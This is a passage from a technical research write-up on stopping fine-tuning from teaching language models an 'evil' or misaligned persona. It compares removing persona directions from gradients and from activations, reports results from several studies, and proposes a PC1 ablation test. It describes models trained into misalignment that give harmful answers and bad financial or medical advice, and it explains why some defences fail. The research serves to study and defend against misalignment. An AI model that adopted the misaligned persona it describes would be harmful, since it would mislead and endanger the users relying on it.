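Forcing a sign strengthens the push as well as reversing it, because the components at different tokens normally cancel. Suppose four tokens have components of 3, −2, 1 and −1 along the persona vector, which sum to 1. Removing the components brings the sum to 0. Forcing a negative sign gives −3, −2, −1 and −1, which sum to −7, so a weak push towards the trait becomes a push away from it that is seven times as strong. A gentler alternative would reverse every component, using $\tilde g = g - 2s\,v$, which gives a sum of −1.

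The extra pressure also damages the model. Forcing a positive sign with no defence cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 out of 100, so the "evil" score of 96.1 comes from a badly impaired model. On normal data, coherence was 47.5 at the end of the run. Forcing a negative sign did less harm, leaving coherence at 81.8, so its "evil" score of 0.5 is more convincing.

Longer runs collapse even with the negative sign. Over three epochs, the training loss fell to 2.03, then rose to 7.61, and the model was writing nonsense by the end. The average component of its layer-20 activations along the "evil" vector went from −22.8 to −859.8. Ordinary steering moved it only to −30.2, where it settled. Grant and colleagues explain that the push from steering fades as the activations adjust to the vector and the data, whereas forcing the sign keeps pushing them in the same direction. They produced the same collapse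 with steering alone by raising its strength from 2 to between 100 and 5,000.

Removing the gradient's component along $v$ may be a weaker intervention than it seems, because the weights mix directions and a gradient with no component along $v$ can still move the activations along $v$. Suppose $v$ is horizontal and the weights turn the descent direction $(a, b)$ into the activation change $(2a + b,\; a + 2b)$. The descent direction $(1, 4)$ then moves the activation by $(6, 9)$. Removing its horizontal component leaves $(0, 4)$, which moves the activation by $(4, 8)$, so two thirds of the movement along $v$ remains.

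AdamW can also bring back part of what the experimenter removed. The descent direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to (2, −1), but AdamW's first step changes it to roughly (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to (2, −1). A third possibility is that the model learned to be "evil" through directions unrelated to the persona vector. Measuring how far the finished model's activations had moved along $v$ would help distinguish these explanations.

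### Removing a subspace from activations or from weight gradients

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares removing a subspace in two places. The subspace comes from the contrast between reckless and careful speakers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. It has at most four dimensions out of 5,120 at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The model then trained on risky financial advice, and a judge measured how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

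In the first experiment, the author removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace at one layer, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = (I - P)\,h, \qquad P = QQ^\top .$$

The author switched this off before testing the model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, averaged over three training runs, and was 0.024% after a second epoch. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%.

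The second experiment left the activations alone and filtered the weight gradients. It used low-rank adapters only on the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream. An adapter's change to a matrix is the product $BA$, in which $B$ determines the output directions. The filter removed the subspace from the gradient of $B$:

$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,\nabla B .$$

Here $U$ combines the subspaces from the three layers and has at most 12 dimensions. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it.

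| Intervention during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Control for that experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Weight gradients kept only inside the subspace | 11.5% | 26.7% |

The failure of the weight filter agrees with Grant and colleagues' result for removal. In both cases, the model learned the behaviour even though training had no direct gradient towards the chosen directions. One possible reason is that unchanged weights can produce more output along a direction when their inputs change. For example, if a weight adds 0.5 along the subspace for every unit of some input, and training in earlier layers raises that input from 2 to 6, the output along the subspace rises from 1 to 3.

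Removing the subspace from the activations is a much broader intervention. Later layers no longer receive it, so the model makes different predictions and different errors on the training data. The removal also eliminates the gradient component along the subspace, because the chain rule multiplies the backward signal by the same matrix $I - P$. The fall to 0.0% doesn't show which of these changes mattered, so it isn't evidence that this gradient component causes the learning.

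It is also unclear whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to learn from this dataset. The model stopped giving bad financial advice too, and the rate on financial questions fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The judge scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, so a general rise in alignment would lower both. The random control is also weak because it matches the dimension of the persona subspace but not the share of the activations that lies in it. A random subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space normally contains very little of the activations.

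Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned published model lowered its misalignment rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The trained behaviour may therefore also depend on something outside the subspace, although the paper notes that removing the subspace after training may be a weaker intervention.

The fourth row of the table reports the opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, much as Dom-SGD keeps only the part in the steep directions. The model still gave misaligned answers, but less often, and its rate of bad financial advice fell from 0.801 to 0.507. Without a run confined to 12 random directions, we can't tell whether the persona subspace is especially good at producing misalignment or whether many small subspaces would have the same effect.

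### Separating the forward pass from the gradient

Casademunt and colleagues had introduced a similar method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. It removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning and leaves the finished model unmodified. One way to choose the directions is PCA on the differences between a model's activations before and after an earlier fine-tuning run. Drake and Eberstadt summarise the method's results on insecure code as roughly a tenfold reduction in misalignment for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a sixfold one for Mistral-Small-24B.

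The method's developers later tested two partial versions of it on these models. One subtracts the projection from the activations but treats it as a constant during back-propagation, so the gradient passes through unchanged. The other leaves the activations alone and removes only the gradient component.

| Version | Activation that later layers receive | Descent direction passed back |
|---|---|---|
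| Full method | $(I-P)\,h$ | $(I-P)\,g$ |
| Activations only | $(I-P)\,h$ | $g$ |
| Gradient only | $h$ | $(I-P)\,g$ |

In one model, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, changing only the activations didn't reduce misalignment at all, but changing only the gradient recovered most of the full method's effect. The developers don't know why the two models differ.

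Changing only the gradient is the same operation as Grant and colleagues' removal, except that it uses several directions. It could succeed here and fail on the "evil" data for two plausible reasons. First, the PCA directions come from an actual fine-tuning run, so they are more likely to cover the routes that training takes. Second, a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned elsewhere, so blocking one route to misalignment may leave it free to learn only the code. In the "evil" data, the trait is part of the answers the model has to predict, so training keeps pushing towards it by whatever routes remain.

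Setting a component of the activations to zero can also act as steering. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Grant and colleagues measured an average component of −22.9 along the "evil" vector at layer 20 on the training text. Setting it to zero would move the activations by 22.9 towards "evil", four times the shift of 5.7 caused by undefended fine-tuning. This would act like the steering defence, supplying the trait so that the weights don't have to. Chen and colleagues proposed this as the reason why concept ablation works for some traits. An experimenter can avoid the shift by setting the component to its average value instead of zero:

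$$h' = h - P\,(h - \bar h) .$$

Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the misaligned persona. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, while steering along random directions left the rate at or below its usual level. The result held across three training seeds. The model probably learned to compensate for the steering and kept doing so after the steering stopped. In another of their experiments, restricting fine-tuning to be perpendicular to the persona direction reduced misalignment, so two interventions that both seem to suppress a direction can have opposite effects.

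### A test of the leading component

None of these experiments intervened on the leading component (PC1) of a per-example gradient matrix. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on the same data in four ways: with unchanged gradients, with PC1 removed, with the behavioural direction removed, and with a random direction removed that accounts for an equal share of the gradients' squared length. The comparison would show whether the model learns the trait more slowly or less strongly without PC1, and whether any equally large change to the gradient would have the same effect.

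The experimenter should change the gradient at every layer, using a PC1 computed separately for each. If the experimenter changes the gradient only at layer 20, the weights in later layers still receive their usual gradients. The experimenter should also recompute PC1 at intervals, since the PC1 from step 0 may soon stop being the leading component.

Matching the energy is difficult. Suppose PC1 has a share of 60%, PC2 has 10% and the behavioural direction has 5%. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions has an average share of only 0.03%, so removing it barely changes the gradient. No single direction perpendicular to PC1 can match PC1 either, because each has a share of at most 10%, and all of them together hold only 40%.

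The experimenter can instead shrink PC1 until the change is as large as removing the behavioural direction. If a fraction $r$ of each gradient's component along PC1 is subtracted, the subtracted part has $r^2 f_1$ of the gradients' total squared length. Setting this equal to the behavioural direction's 5% gives $r = \sqrt{0.05/0.60}$, or 0.29. For the random control, the experimenter can draw a random unit vector from the span of a group of later components whose average share is 5%, since the vector will also have that share on average. All three interventions then subtract about the same squared length. A separate run with PC1 removed entirely would still help show whether the model can learn the trait without it.

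PC1 and the behavioural direction may overlap, in which case removing one also removes part of the other. Another run should therefore remove only the part of PC1 that is perpendicular to the behavioural direction. If this protects the model as well as removing all of PC1 does, the overlap isn't what matters. Every version needs several training seeds, because even the random directions changed Grant and colleagues' scores by up to 7.4 points. The experimenter should also measure coherence and a harmless skill learned from the same data, such as writing in capitals, to see whether the intervention prevents the trait or just slows all learning.

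The test needs a different form when PC1 comes from gradient differences, as it does when Grant and colleagues compare steering with prompts. Let $g$ be the ordinary descent direction at a token and $g'$ the one with the defence in place. The experimenter can undo the defence's effect along PC1 alone, or apply that effect alone:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{undo:} \quad & \tilde g = g' - \big((g' - g) \cdot v_1\big)\, v_1 \\ \text{apply:} \quad & \tilde g = g + \big((g' - g) \cdot v_1\big)\, v_1 \end{aligned}$$

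If PC1 is horizontal, $g$ is (1, 4) and $g'$ is (−2, 5), the first formula gives (1, 5) and the second gives (−2, 4). If the model still learns the trait when trained with the first formula, the defence depends on its effect along PC1. If training with the second formula prevents the trait, the effect along PC1 is enough without the rest of the defence.
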